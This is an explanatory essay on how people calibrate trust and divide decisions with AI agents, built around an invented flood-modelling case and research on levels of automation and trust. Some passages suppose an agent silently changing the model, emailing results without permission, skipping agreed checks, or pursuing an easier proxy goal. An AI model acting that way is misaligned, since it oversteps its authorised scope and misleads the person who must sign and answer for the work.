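# When people trust a machine to take the initiative in complex shared work

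## What it means to let a machine take the initiative

Human-machine collaboration is work that a person and a computer system do together towards one result. In the simplest arrangement, the person decides each step and the machine carries it out. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools such as code and simulation software to do multi-step work, can also decide steps for itself. Anyone who works with one therefore has to choose how much to let it decide. Psychologists, engineers and management scholars have studied that choice largely as a matter of trust.

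In an invented case, a hydrologist and an agent are building a flood-risk model for a river town. The council will use their map of the streets that a severe flood would cover, and a report explaining it, to decide where to build a wall. The hydrologist will sign the report. The pair began with a one-dimensional model, which computes the water level at a series of points along the river. After two days, the agent writes that this model cannot reproduce the high-water marks that the last big flood left on streets well away from the channel. It proposes switching to a two-dimensional model, which computes depth and flow on a grid covering the whole town, then refitting the model to the old flood, rerunning the scenarios and drafting the report. The hydrologist can answer yes, no, or "show me first".

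The proposal may well be right, but if the hydrologist accepts it and says nothing more, the agent will choose not only the software but also how buildings block the water in the model and how fast the water runs down a paved street.

### Initiative and handover

Taking the initiative, or "the lead", in shared work means deciding the next step without waiting for an instruction. *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, a 1997 paper by Chu-Carroll and Brown of Bell Laboratories, distinguishes dialogue initiative from task initiative. In its example, a student wants to take a particular course to meet a seminar requirement and asks an adviser who teaches it. If the adviser only names the teacher, she takes neither kind of initiative. If she replies that the student lacks a prerequisite, she takes the dialogue initiative by steering the conversation to correct a false belief,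 but she leaves the planning to the student. If she also recommends another course that would meet the requirement, she takes the task initiative too, because she is now directing how the student meets it.

Chu-Carroll and Brown argue that taking the task initiative always means taking the dialogue initiative too, because proposing an action is an attempt to get the other party to agree to it. This is true of partners who can only talk, but an agent with tools can change the model without saying anything, and so take the task initiative without the dialogue initiative. The hydrologist's agent asked whether to switch. If it had switched without asking, she would have lost the decision without knowing there was one to make.

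The same distinction applies to her possible answers. If she says yes, the agent takes the lead on the task, and if she says no, she keeps it. If she says "Show me first," the agent leads the conversation for a while, since it must explain and she must follow, but the decision is still hers.

In mixed-initiative work, either the person or the machine may take the lead, and the lead can pass between them. Carbonell used the phrase in 1970 for a teaching program that drew on a network of facts instead of a script typed in by a teacher, so that student and computer could both ask and answer questions. The student and computer shared the lead in a conversation, but the hydrologist has to share the lead on the task as well.

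In a handover, a person gives the machine the lead over stated decisions, for a stated time and within stated limits. The limits define the authorised scope, the set of actions the person has allowed, expressly or by clear implication. Someone who says "Yes, go ahead" states almost none of this. A fuller answer might be "Switch the method, refit it by tomorrow evening, leave the rainfall scenarios alone and send nothing to the council." Handovers vary in degree, and engineers grade them on scales called levels of automation. "Show me first" is about the simplest rule for when an agent should act and when it should ask.

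The kind of decision that changes hands also matters. Planning decisions are about what to do and what counts as done, while execution decisions are about how to do it. The agent's request is partly about planning, though it looks like a request about execution. A good match with the old high-water marks has become the test of a good model without the hydrologist ever choosing that test.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

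In everyday speech, people don't usually distinguish between trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the machine when it could fail them. Reliance is actually using the machine's work or letting it act. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves trust, whatever anyone believes about it.

This sense of "trust" is close to the standard one in management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of the research on people and machines, instead define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation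 characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, an attitude comes one step before a willingness. The difference hardly matters for the hydrologist, because both definitions distinguish her trust from how she acts on it.

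How much people rely on a machine can differ widely from how much they trust it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and go ahead only if their trust is greater. So the hydrologist could let the agent change the method in a rough draft but refuse in the version the council will build from, even if she trusts the agent just as much. She could also say yes with very little trust, because the council meets on Thursday and she has no time to do the work herself. Lee and See name several factors besides trust that affect reliance, including workload, lack of time, the effort of starting the automation, and the operator's confidence in her own skill. Someone who watched her accept the proposal would therefore learn that she relied on the agent, but little about why.

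Calibrated trust rises and falls with the machine's trustworthiness on the task in hand. Over-trust is more trust than the machine deserves, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. They link these attitudes to two kinds of error that Parasuraman and Riley had described in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. A further term, abuse, covers designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

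The right general level of trust is not enough. Lee and See also require what they call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the agent is excellent at fitting models and hopeless at choosing rainfall scenarios, and the hydrologist feels mildly confident about both, her trust has poor resolution even though its average may be about right. They also ask for specificity, which means that trust should attach to particular functions and change when conditions change. The agent may deserve a good deal of trust on a river with sixty years of gauge records and much less on an ungauged stream that joins it. A handover that covers stated decisions needs this fine-grained trust. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about people when they say that "Do you trust them?" has to become "trust them to do what?"

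Much of this work has the weakness of equating a machine's trustworthiness with how well it can perform. Lee and See's diagram of calibration measures trustworthiness simply by the automation's capability. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass's 2020 overview of mathematical models of trust, *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, openly adopts a "performance-centric" view in which nobody expects deception or security breaches from the machine. That simplification suits a controller with a fixed job better than it suits the flood agent. A very capable agent that worked hard at the wrong goal would deserve little trust, and a hydrologist who matched her trust to its capability alone would be over-trusting it.

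### What trust rests on

The literature has two standard lists of the grounds of trust. Mayer and colleagues, writing about people in organisations, name three grounds. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other wants to do them good, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. A person who consistently follows the principle of profit at any price therefore lacks integrity in this sense, unless the truster approves of that principle.

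Lee and See likewise group the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See match ability from the earlier list with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose.

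| Ground of trust in people | Ground of trust in automation | What the hydrologist needs to know | Where it bears on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Can the agent build a sound two-dimensional model of this town, and could she do it better? | Choosing which decisions to hand over; comparing its ability with her own |
| Integrity | Process | Does it use methods she would accept, and stay inside the limits she set? | Judging whether it respects limits; checking work that is hard to follow |
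| Benevolence | Purpose | Is it working towards a safe town or towards something easier to measure? | Judging whether it shares her aim; deciding how often it must ask |

The terms correspond only loosely in places, and the differences matter for agents. Process, in the sense of a suitable algorithm, differs from integrity. An agent could run an excellent flood simulation and then email the results to the council without being asked. It could also respect every limit but use a method that no hydrologist would defend. The middle row of the table therefore needs separate checks for method and conduct.

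Accounts of trust also classify reliability differently. An earlier scheme of trust between managers made it a separate dimension, Mayer and colleagues treat a lack of it as damage to a person's integrity, and Lee and See count it as part of performance. If the agent skips an agreed validation run, the hydrologist has to work out whether this is a problem of performance or integrity. Weak skill calls for smaller tasks, but a habit of dropping agreed steps calls for tighter limits and more checking, however good the rest of the work is.

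Purpose and benevolence are the worst fit. Lee and See write that automation "lacks intentionality", so the purpose a person finds in it is its designers' purpose. This works for an autopilot, because its designers meant it to fly aircraft and the pilot wants to fly one. But the developer of a general-purpose agent did not have this town in mind. Knowing what the developer intended gives the hydrologist some idea of how the agent will behave, but she still can't tell from that whether the agent has taken her aim to be the safety of the town or a close match with the old high-water marks.

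The factors in these lists could justify trust, but they aren't always what produces it. Lee and See describe people forming trust by reasoning about evidence, by judging category and reputation, as when a patient trusts a doctor for being a doctor, and by responding with feeling. In their account, trust is ultimately a feeling, and feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. The hydrologist might trust the proposal because the model reproduces past floods, because a colleague praised the agent, or because the agent's message was courteous and well written. Only the model's record on past floods bears directly on how well this agent can do this job. The colleague's praise is useful evidence if the colleague used the agent on similar work, but the agent's courtesy is no evidence of its ability.

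People also infer one ground for trust from another. When they see good results, they suppose that a sound method produced them and that a good aim lay behind the method. Lee and See note that trust based on a single ground tends to be fragile, while trust based on several can be robust. So it matters whether the hydrologist has separate evidence for each row of the table, or has evidence only of performance and has guessed the rest.

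### Whether "trust" is the right word for a machine

Some researchers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, start from the premise that a trusting relationship needs two parties who both understand what trust is. A person who depends on a machine that lacks this understanding has only confidence in its performance. They add that when a machine fails, people, strictly speaking, regard the manufacturer as untrustworthy rather than the machine, because the machine has no free will. An example from Mayer and colleagues can also support this view. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather, because he has not made himself vulnerable to another party.

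The reply to this objection is that "trust" describes the person who trusts. Lee and See define trust as an attitude of the truster and say explicitly that its object can be automation or another person. The definition that Mayer and colleagues give is harder to apply to a machine, since it covers a party "who is perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". But it requires only that the trustor perceive volition. A hydrologist who reads the agent's message as a partner's proposal meets this condition, whatever goes on inside the software, while a farmer who looks at a cloud does not. Abbass and colleagues themselves call their distinction a guiding principle and allow that others may count these cases as forms of trust.

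Much of the dispute is thus about vocabulary. For anyone deciding on a handover, it is more useful to treat trust as an attitude, because the hydrologist's trust in the machine can be too high before the hydrologist has done anything, and the word "rely" doesn't describe that.

The objection is right, though, that trust between people has supports that a machine may lack. A person may behave well to win a good response, and each side knows that the other is watching and forming a view. Lee and See find no such symmetry between people and machines. A junior colleague who drew a wrong flood map would be ashamed and might lose the next job. The hydrologist has no good reason to assume that anything similar restrains the agent, but she may assume it anyway. Lee and See warn that people may credit automation with intentions and motives as it grows more sophisticated and takes on human traits such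 as speech. An agent that writes fluent, considerate messages encourages this. It is accurate to say that she trusts the agent, but the responsibility stays entirely with her and the people who built it.

### Why complexity matters

Conceptual complexity is the difficulty of framing a problem and judging the answers, and it depends little on the number of steps. Running the flood model on five hundred rainfall scenarios takes many steps, but the runs are easy to check because each one either finishes or crashes, and the water that enters the grid must equal the water that leaves plus the water that stays. Deciding how severe a flood the wall should withstand takes few steps but is much harder, as is deciding whether a wall that keeps the centre dry by raising the river downstream would count as a success.

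This kind of difficulty makes a handover attractive. Lee and See argue that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, and lets people replace fixed procedures with expectations about what others can do. People need trust less in stable, well-structured settings, where they can rely on procedures. The hydrologist cannot write a procedure for a problem she has not finished framing, and she does not have the weeks it would take to build both models and compare them, so an agent that offers to work the problem out is offering the help she needs most.

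The same difficulty makes the result hard to judge. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the automation. This implies that people depend on trust most when they have the least information to calibrate it. Severe floods may come decades apart, so the hydrologist will not learn from experience in time whether the map was right.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A modelling error that makes water appear from nowhere may take days to find and a minute to confirm once someone has pointed to the line of code. Handing over work like that carries little risk. The risk is mainly in decisions that are hard to make and also hard to judge afterwards. The agent's proposal contains both easily checked decisions and ones that are hard to judge. Someone can use the old high-water marks to check in an afternoon whether the two-dimensional model fits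 the last flood better. But the wall may have to hold back a larger flood, and rerunning the model won't show whether the last flood is the right one to fit.

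## Choosing which decisions to hand over

The agent's proposal to switch models contains many decisions, and a single answer to "how autonomous should it be?" would treat them all alike. The hydrologist might let the agent pick a file format without telling her, but she would be alarmed if it also decided, without telling her, what size of flood the wall must withstand. Engineers began with that single question, and later methods for dividing up decisions mostly address its shortcomings.

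### From one scale to four

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build a robot to do such work alone, so they looked for ways to get some of the benefits of automation without fully automating the work. One result was a scale of ten levels of automation. Their original table ran to three pages, but most later work uses a condensed list. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce and criticise that list in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*.

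| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
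| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The agent's request to switch models is at level 5. If the hydrologist approves it and adds nothing, the choices that follow from the switch are made at other levels. She unintentionally sets the treatment of the buildings at level 9, where she will hear about it only if the agent happens to mention it.

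The original table's title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", but Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers went on to apply it to whole systems of people and machines. Sheridan himself later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the scale separately to four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Designers can set a separate level for each. In the flood project, the agent might collect gauge records and ground surveys and refit the model at level 7, telling the hydrologist afterwards what it did. She might hold it to level 3 on the rainfall scenarios, so that it offers a few and she picks. Sending the report could stay at level 1.

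In this model, the choice of each level depends first on how it affects the person's own performance, including workload and awareness of the situation, and second on the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. Parasuraman and colleagues put human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give them the new task of coordinating with the machine. For example, a hydrologist who hands over model fitting has to check the fitted models instead, and she may be worse at checking than at fitting.

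The model's predictions have had a mixed reception. In a reply to a critique by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems designers of real systems face.

Even four scales are too few for the flood model, because "deciding what to do" covers both choosing the map's colours and choosing which flood the wall must hold back, and no single level suits both.

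### What a level leaves out

"Autonomous" has two meanings. Johnson and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, which is how far a machine can operate without outside help, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that does a room unaided is self-sufficient. The flood agent might be able to build the entire model unaided, yet have to wait for the hydrologist to approve each step. It would then be highly self-sufficient but barely self-directed, and a middling score on a single scale of autonomy would misrepresent both.

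The levels may not even run from less to more machine control. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when a machine has the seemingly modest role of offering a few options, but filters them first and leaves the person no other way of knowing what they were. Suppose an agent makes the important decision by dropping the rainfall scenario in which two storms arrive a day apart, then lets the hydrologist choose freely among three others.

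A machine's autonomy also depends on how someone defines the task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Their makers designed them to complete the course by themselves, but even a car that did so could not have gone out for groceries. Some of the cars that failed could follow a road without traffic, and would count as fully autonomous if that were the task. Almost any machine is autonomous if the task is small enough. Saying that an agent can do the flood model on its own therefore means little until someone specifies whether the work includes deciding what the model is for.

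The most serious objection to levels is that they describe the person and the computer separately, even though what one does changes what the other needs. At level 6, for example, the computer acts unless the person vetoes it in time, so the person has to keep watch. Johnson and colleagues grant that the four types proposed in 2000 show real differences between functions, but argue that the types leave out this mutual dependence, as the single scale did.

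Giving two decisions to different parties does not make them independent, and flood modelling has many examples. Suppose a hydrologist decides how much the buildings in a model block water, then tells an agent to refit the model by adjusting the roughness of the streets, a number for how much each surface slows the water. If she has made the buildings block too much, the agent can still match the high-water marks from the last flood by making the streets smoother than they are. Each would have done its own job, but the model would fit that flood for the wrong reasons and might go wrong on a larger one.

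### Working through four decisions

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns the criticism into a method for people who design robots. The method starts from capacity, meaning all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that one party needs to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks some of this has a hard dependence on someone else, because the work cannot go ahead without help. In a soft dependence, the party could manage alone, but help would make the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain.

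In interdependence analysis, a designer breaks a task into small steps. For each step, the designer names one party as the performer and gives it one of four grades: can do the step alone, can do it but not with perfect reliability, can do only part of it, or cannot do it. The designer then grades the other party as a supporter, whose help could make the work more efficient, could make it more reliable, is required, or is impossible. Finally, the designer swaps the parties' roles and grades them again.

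Relying on help creates new needs. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way, for example, needs a means of telling the dog where to go. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask whether each party in every arrangement can see what it needs to know about the other, predict what the other will do, and direct it. If the agent sets the street roughness with the hydrologist's support, she needs to see the values, know when the agent will change them, and be able to overrule any of them.

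Someone deciding who should do a particular task needs the separate grades, because a total can hide what each team member can do. In *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) number the grades from 3 down to 0 and add them up for each member of a simulated team in a maze. They treat a low total as a sign that a team member is less flexible, which is reasonable. But two of the four roles tie at 9 as performers, even though the collector can gather tokens but needs support to help a teammate, and the neutral agent can help teammates but cannot gather tokens at all.

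Capacity is also only part of the matter. Baber and colleagues suggest that a team may do better to pass over the most suitable member for a function if the others trust it too little. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, build trust into the table itself. For each small task, they consider the person alone, the machine alone and the two acting jointly, and put three yes-or-no questions to each:

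- Can they do it?
- Will they do it? This covers everything besides ability that bears on the choice to do the task well, including benevolence and integrity.
- Do outside conditions, such as permissions, allow it?

A single "no" rules out that performer. The answers leave up to five possible arrangements: the person alone, the machine alone, the person leading with the machine's support, the machine leading with the person's support, or a joint action that needs both.

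Centeio Jorge and colleagues use the example of making fries with a kitchen robot. The robot is not allowed to hold a knife, so the person has to chop. The person does not know how to fry and is afraid of burns, so the robot has to do the frying. Either of them can wash the potatoes, alone or with the other. Where their table allows several arrangements, the researchers leave the choice to the user, because it depends on how much risk the user sees and on factors such as workload and time.

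The same reasoning applies to four decisions in the flood model. The entries are invented, like the case.

| Decision | What the agent can do | What the hydrologist can add | Willingness and permission | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How rough each surface is | All of it, with some odd values | Would catch the odd values | No obstacle | The agent, with her support |
| Which buildings let water through | Part of it, since the survey shows outlines and no openings | Required, since she knows the streets | No obstacle | Both, jointly |
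| What test the model must pass | Can calculate any test she names | Knows what the council will use the map for | Unclear whether it shares her aim; she signs the report | The hydrologist, with its support |
| When to send the map to the council | All of it | Nothing the agent lacks | She has not allowed it | The hydrologist alone |

Anyone can send an email, so the last decision would go to the agent if capacity were the only test, but it depends on who has permission. The work on the buildings should be divided by capacity, because the agent cannot see from an outline that the covered market is open at both ends, and she cannot work through several thousand buildings before Thursday. The agent could process the outlines and list the large public buildings for her to mark.

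The hardest row is the test that the model must pass. In its proposal, the agent assumed that this would be a match with the old high-water marks. The hydrologist may still want the agent's help in choosing a test, such as a list of alternatives with the present model's results on each. She should then ask what the agent left off the list, for the same reason she should ask about the missing storms.

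The two middle columns show why the agent can lead on roughness but not on the buildings, but they don't show how the rows affect each other. An error in one can hide an error in the other, so she would do better to settle the buildings first and then let the agent fit the roughness within a range she finds plausible for a real street. She needs to know how the model works to see this, because adding rows to the table would not show it.

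There is little evidence that such tables improve decisions. Centeio Jorge and colleagues tried an early version on four researchers, who found it overwhelming to fill in, and then discussed a simpler one with a group of five that included two firefighters. The participants saw uses for it, but no one compared teams that had used the table with teams that had not. The table's yes-or-no answers also drop the earlier method's distinction between "can" and "can, most of the time". The table is most useful for making someone write down a decision that would otherwise go unnoticed.

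### How people divide decisions in practice

Few people draw up a table of who decides what before they start work with an agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how decisions are divided in practice between users and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as the choice of approach, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run, and then credited each one to the user or to Claude.

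On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A cautious person might choose roughly this division on purpose, but it is less safe than it looks because an execution decision can also change the result. The switch to a two-dimensional model would count as planning, since it is a choice of approach. The treatment of the covered market would probably count as execution, because it takes only a few lines in an input file, yet it could move the edge of the flood by a street.

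In the same study, Claude took an average of around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, after each message from the user. The average was about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. People who let Claude plan also tended to let it work for longer between messages.

Greater expertise also went with longer stretches of work. A typical message from a user the model rated as a novice at the task set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Other differences between the sessions seem to account for much of the gap in actions. Each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions after controlling for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. That compounds to about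 40% more actions from novice to expert, whereas the unadjusted figure for experts is 2.4 times the figure for novices.

The number of actions an agent takes does not measure how much the user trusts it or how much of the lead she has given away. A long run of work may follow because the user has left the plan to the agent, or because she has stated the plan so exactly that the agent has nothing to ask. If the hydrologist writes "use last year's ground survey, keep the railway embankment as a barrier, and refit only the street roughness", the agent may work for an hour without further instruction, even though she made all three of those decisions herself.

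The study has several limitations. Anthropic was examining its own product, and a model made every classification by reading a transcript. The company checked the labels against automatic records of each session and against a stronger model, which agreed on the majority of sessions, leaving room for a good deal of error. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely users framed their instructions and by who corrected whom, so the rating partly reflects how the session went. The study also left out non-interactive use, a substantial share of the total, in which users probably direct less of the work. Finally, the researchers could not observe what happened to the work afterwards, so the data don't show whether the habit described by the 70% and 20% figures is a good one.

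*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people keep the dangerous steps for themselves, using 73 undergraduates and a website for managing posts and users. Each student did 16 small tasks that involved creating, reading, updating or deleting something. One group had only the ordinary buttons and forms. A second could use those or ask an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

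In the two groups that had the assistant, students' use of it did not differ significantly by type of operation. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for deleting, nearly the same number for reading, and 0.25 for updating. Students who were cautious about deletion would have been expected to use it less for deleting than for updating. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variance in use. Even instructing students to rely on the assistant raised its use only modestly.

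Dizon and colleagues rightly call the finding on operations inconclusive. They counted messages, so a student who asked the assistant to delete a post and then checked carefully would look the same as one who never checked. All the students did the tasks in the same order, on one website, and a wrong deletion presumably had few consequences for them. The researchers did not measure trust, so it is a guess that the differences between students came from a general readiness to trust machines. The students also only carried out decisions the researchers had already made about each post, so the study cannot show whether people are any more careful with planning decisions.

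Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that people will sort decisions by risk as they work. Dizon and colleagues recommend that designers build confirmations, previews and ways to undo changes into the assistant instead of relying on users to hold back. The hydrologist can similarly write down, before the work starts, that nothing goes to the council without her approval. That rule will already be in place on Wednesday night, when she is tired and the agent has been right all day.

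### Measuring the balance

To see how evenly a person and an agent have shared the lead, someone can go back over their conversation and count. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, do this for pairs working on travel plans, literature reviews and data analysis. In their software, both parties can act in a shared workspace and send messages without waiting for a turn. A language model labels a message as taking the initiative if it directs the work or establishes a shared belief, which puts task initiative and dialogue initiative into one count. The measure, initiative entropy, is then

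H = −Σ pᵢ log_N(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the initiative-taking messages that came from party i, N is the number of parties, and Σ means adding up over all of them. If any party took no initiative at all, Shao and colleagues set H to 0.

With two parties, the logarithm has base 2. If the agent sent 70% of the messages that took the lead and the hydrologist sent 30%, H is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52, or about 0.88. An even split gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the highest possible value, and a 90/10 split gives about 0.47. The special rule that sets the score to 0 when a party is silent makes no difference with two parties, because the score would be 0 anyway. It matters with three, because two members who shared the lead equally and ignored the third would otherwise score 0.63.

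A 70/30 split has an entropy score of 0.88, which looks nearly balanced because entropy falls slowly near an even split. The score is also the same whichever party has the 70%, so you have to look at the shares to see whether the hydrologist or the agent is leading.

A more even split of initiative need not produce better work. Shao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo as agents, with a language model playing the user. On travel planning, the finished plans scored almost the same, 0.641 with GPT-4o and 0.642 with GPT-4-turbo out of a possible 1. Yet initiative entropy, which is higher when initiative is shared more evenly, was 0.42 with GPT-4o and 0.05 with GPT-4-turbo. The GPT-4o team also finished fewer of its plans within the step limit, 75% against 93%. With real users, the best collaborative agents beat agents that worked entirely alone in 86% of comparisons on travel plans and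 66% on literature reviews. These results support letting the person take part, but they don't show how large the person's part should be.

For the flood model, the count leaves out whatever the agent changes without sending a message, and it gives every message the same weight. The agent might send seven messages that take the lead, about grid sizes, file names and the order of the runs, while the hydrologist sends three, in which she chooses the test that the model must pass, rejects a rainfall scenario and holds back the report. The score would be 0.88, even though she made every decision that could put the wall in the wrong place. If the two of them swapped messages, the score would still be 0.88. Counting decisions instead of messages, as Anthropic did, would include the changes made without a message, but choosing a test would still count the same as choosing a file name.

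## Comparing the machine's ability with your own

In the table of four decisions, the hydrologist let the agent lead on fitting the roughness values for the streets. That choice depends on how well she thinks the agent would fit them and how well she thinks she would. If she last fitted a two-dimensional model as a student, she might hand the work over even if she thinks the agent is only fair at it. A colleague who fits one every month might keep the work even after judging the agent to be very good.

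According to much research on automation, people hand over a task when they trust the machine more than they trust themselves to do it. That describes behaviour fairly well. But this comparison leads to good decisions only if people judge both the machine and themselves accurately, and they can be badly wrong about their own ability.

### The pasteurisation plant

The classic evidence comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operator ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or control it by hand. Participants in the first study completed ten training trials and fifty experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust in the system on a ten-point scale after each trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that a pump failed to respond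 accurately on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another.

Trust crept up while the pump worked and fell sharply after the faults. The effect of a fault was also spread over several trials, as Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports. Lee and Moray therefore modelled trust as a time series, in which each rating depends partly on the one before:

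Trust(t) = φ₁Trust(t−1) + A₁Performance(t) + A₁φ₂Performance(t−1) + A₂Fault(t) + A₂φ₃Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number, and φ₁ is the share of trust that carries over from the previous trial. A₁ is the weight of the plant's current performance, and A₂ is the weight of a current fault. The terms with φ₂ and φ₃ account for the continuing effects of performance and faults from the previous trial, and a(t) is random variation.

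The carry-over means that trust lags behind the evidence. Gao and Lee (2006) later modelled the same kind of task in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* and set the carry-over at a half, a value they took from earlier work. Suppose an operator's trust is 8 out of 10 when the evidence starts to justify only 4. Even if she takes in that evidence at once, her trust will be 6 after one trial, 5 after two and 4.5 after three.

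Dekarske and colleagues point out a weakness in the ratings. The instructions told participants to assess the plant's performance and listed trust as one of the criteria, which may have encouraged them to tie their trust to performance and ignore outside causes.

The first model predicts trust, but a person can trust a controller and still work the pump by hand. In the next experiment Lee and Moray also asked participants how confident they were in their own manual control, and modelled how much they used each automatic controller. Gao and Lee list the ingredients of that model, which in outline is:

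Use(t) = φUse(t−1) + A₁[Trust(t) − Self-confidence(t)] + A₂Bias + a(t)

The bracketed term compares trust with self-confidence, so if both rise by two points, the model predicts no change in use. The first term represents habit, since people who used the automatic controller on one trial tend to use it on the next. Bias is each person's standing preference for automatic or manual control, which another of Lee's experiments linked to general attitudes towards automation.

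The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Those figures are high for a study of behaviour, but they shouldn't be attributed to the comparison alone, because the model also includes habit and personal bias. A hydrologist who let the agent fit her last model may let it fit this one mostly out of habit.

Later work supports the comparison in other settings. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in two further process-control simulations. It found the same relationship between trust and task allocation in both cases, though it was weaker with human partners. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran a larger test in which about 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled while matching package codes on the other half of the screen. An automatic alert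 for full trucks was right about 86% of the time, and students twice chose whether to have it on.

Students who never turned the alert on had much more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert. The gap was smaller among those who used it once and smallest among those who used it both times. Trust alone predicted use less well, because it did not differ between the students who used the alert once and those who used it twice. Patton collected the ratings after the students chose, so that the questions would not influence the choices, but some students may then have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done.

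### Why half of the comparison goes out of date

Gao and Lee used these findings to describe how the comparison works from moment to moment. In their model, a person's preference for automation is her trust in the machine minus her self-confidence, but she switches only when the difference passes a threshold in one direction or the other. They included the threshold partly because participants in an experiment on a similar plant usually spent either all of a trial in one mode or none of it. A small error in how a person rates herself can therefore have no effect, or it can switch the whole job between her and the machine.

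The model also accounts for what a person can observe. In that experiment each trial began on automatic, so the 24 participants always saw how the automation was doing, but they saw how well they could run the plant by hand only if they took over. In the model, a person's belief about a capability drifts back towards her initial belief when she gets no new information about it.

This applies closely to the hydrologist. She sees the agent's fitted values whenever it produces some, but she can find out how well she would have fitted them only by doing it herself. After handing the work over for a year, she has seen a year of the agent's results, but her opinion of her own ability still rests on work she did before then. A colleague who refuses to use the agent has recent evidence of their own ability but not of the agent's.

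Better information speeds up learning in the model. One group in the experiment heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, and the other heard meaningless noise. With the values Gao and Lee chose, a participant who heard the useful sound closes half the gap between her belief and the true capability at each step, while one who heard noise closes a tenth. The simulations accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance, but Gao and Lee chose some of the values to fit the same data, so the result is less impressive than an equally accurate prediction would be.

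### How far performance drives trust

If people compared a machine's ability with their own accurately, their trust would closely follow its performance. In 2011, Hancock, Billings and colleagues pooled the available studies of trust in robots. The average correlation with trust across all the factors they considered was 0.26, or about 7% of the variance. In experiments that manipulated a factor, the average effect was 0.71 standard deviations, enough to put about three-quarters of one group above the other group's average. The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, and the researchers found little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered. Most of the studies involved machines with bodies and narrow jobs, so the figures are a historical baseline and don't measure how people trust a language-based agent.

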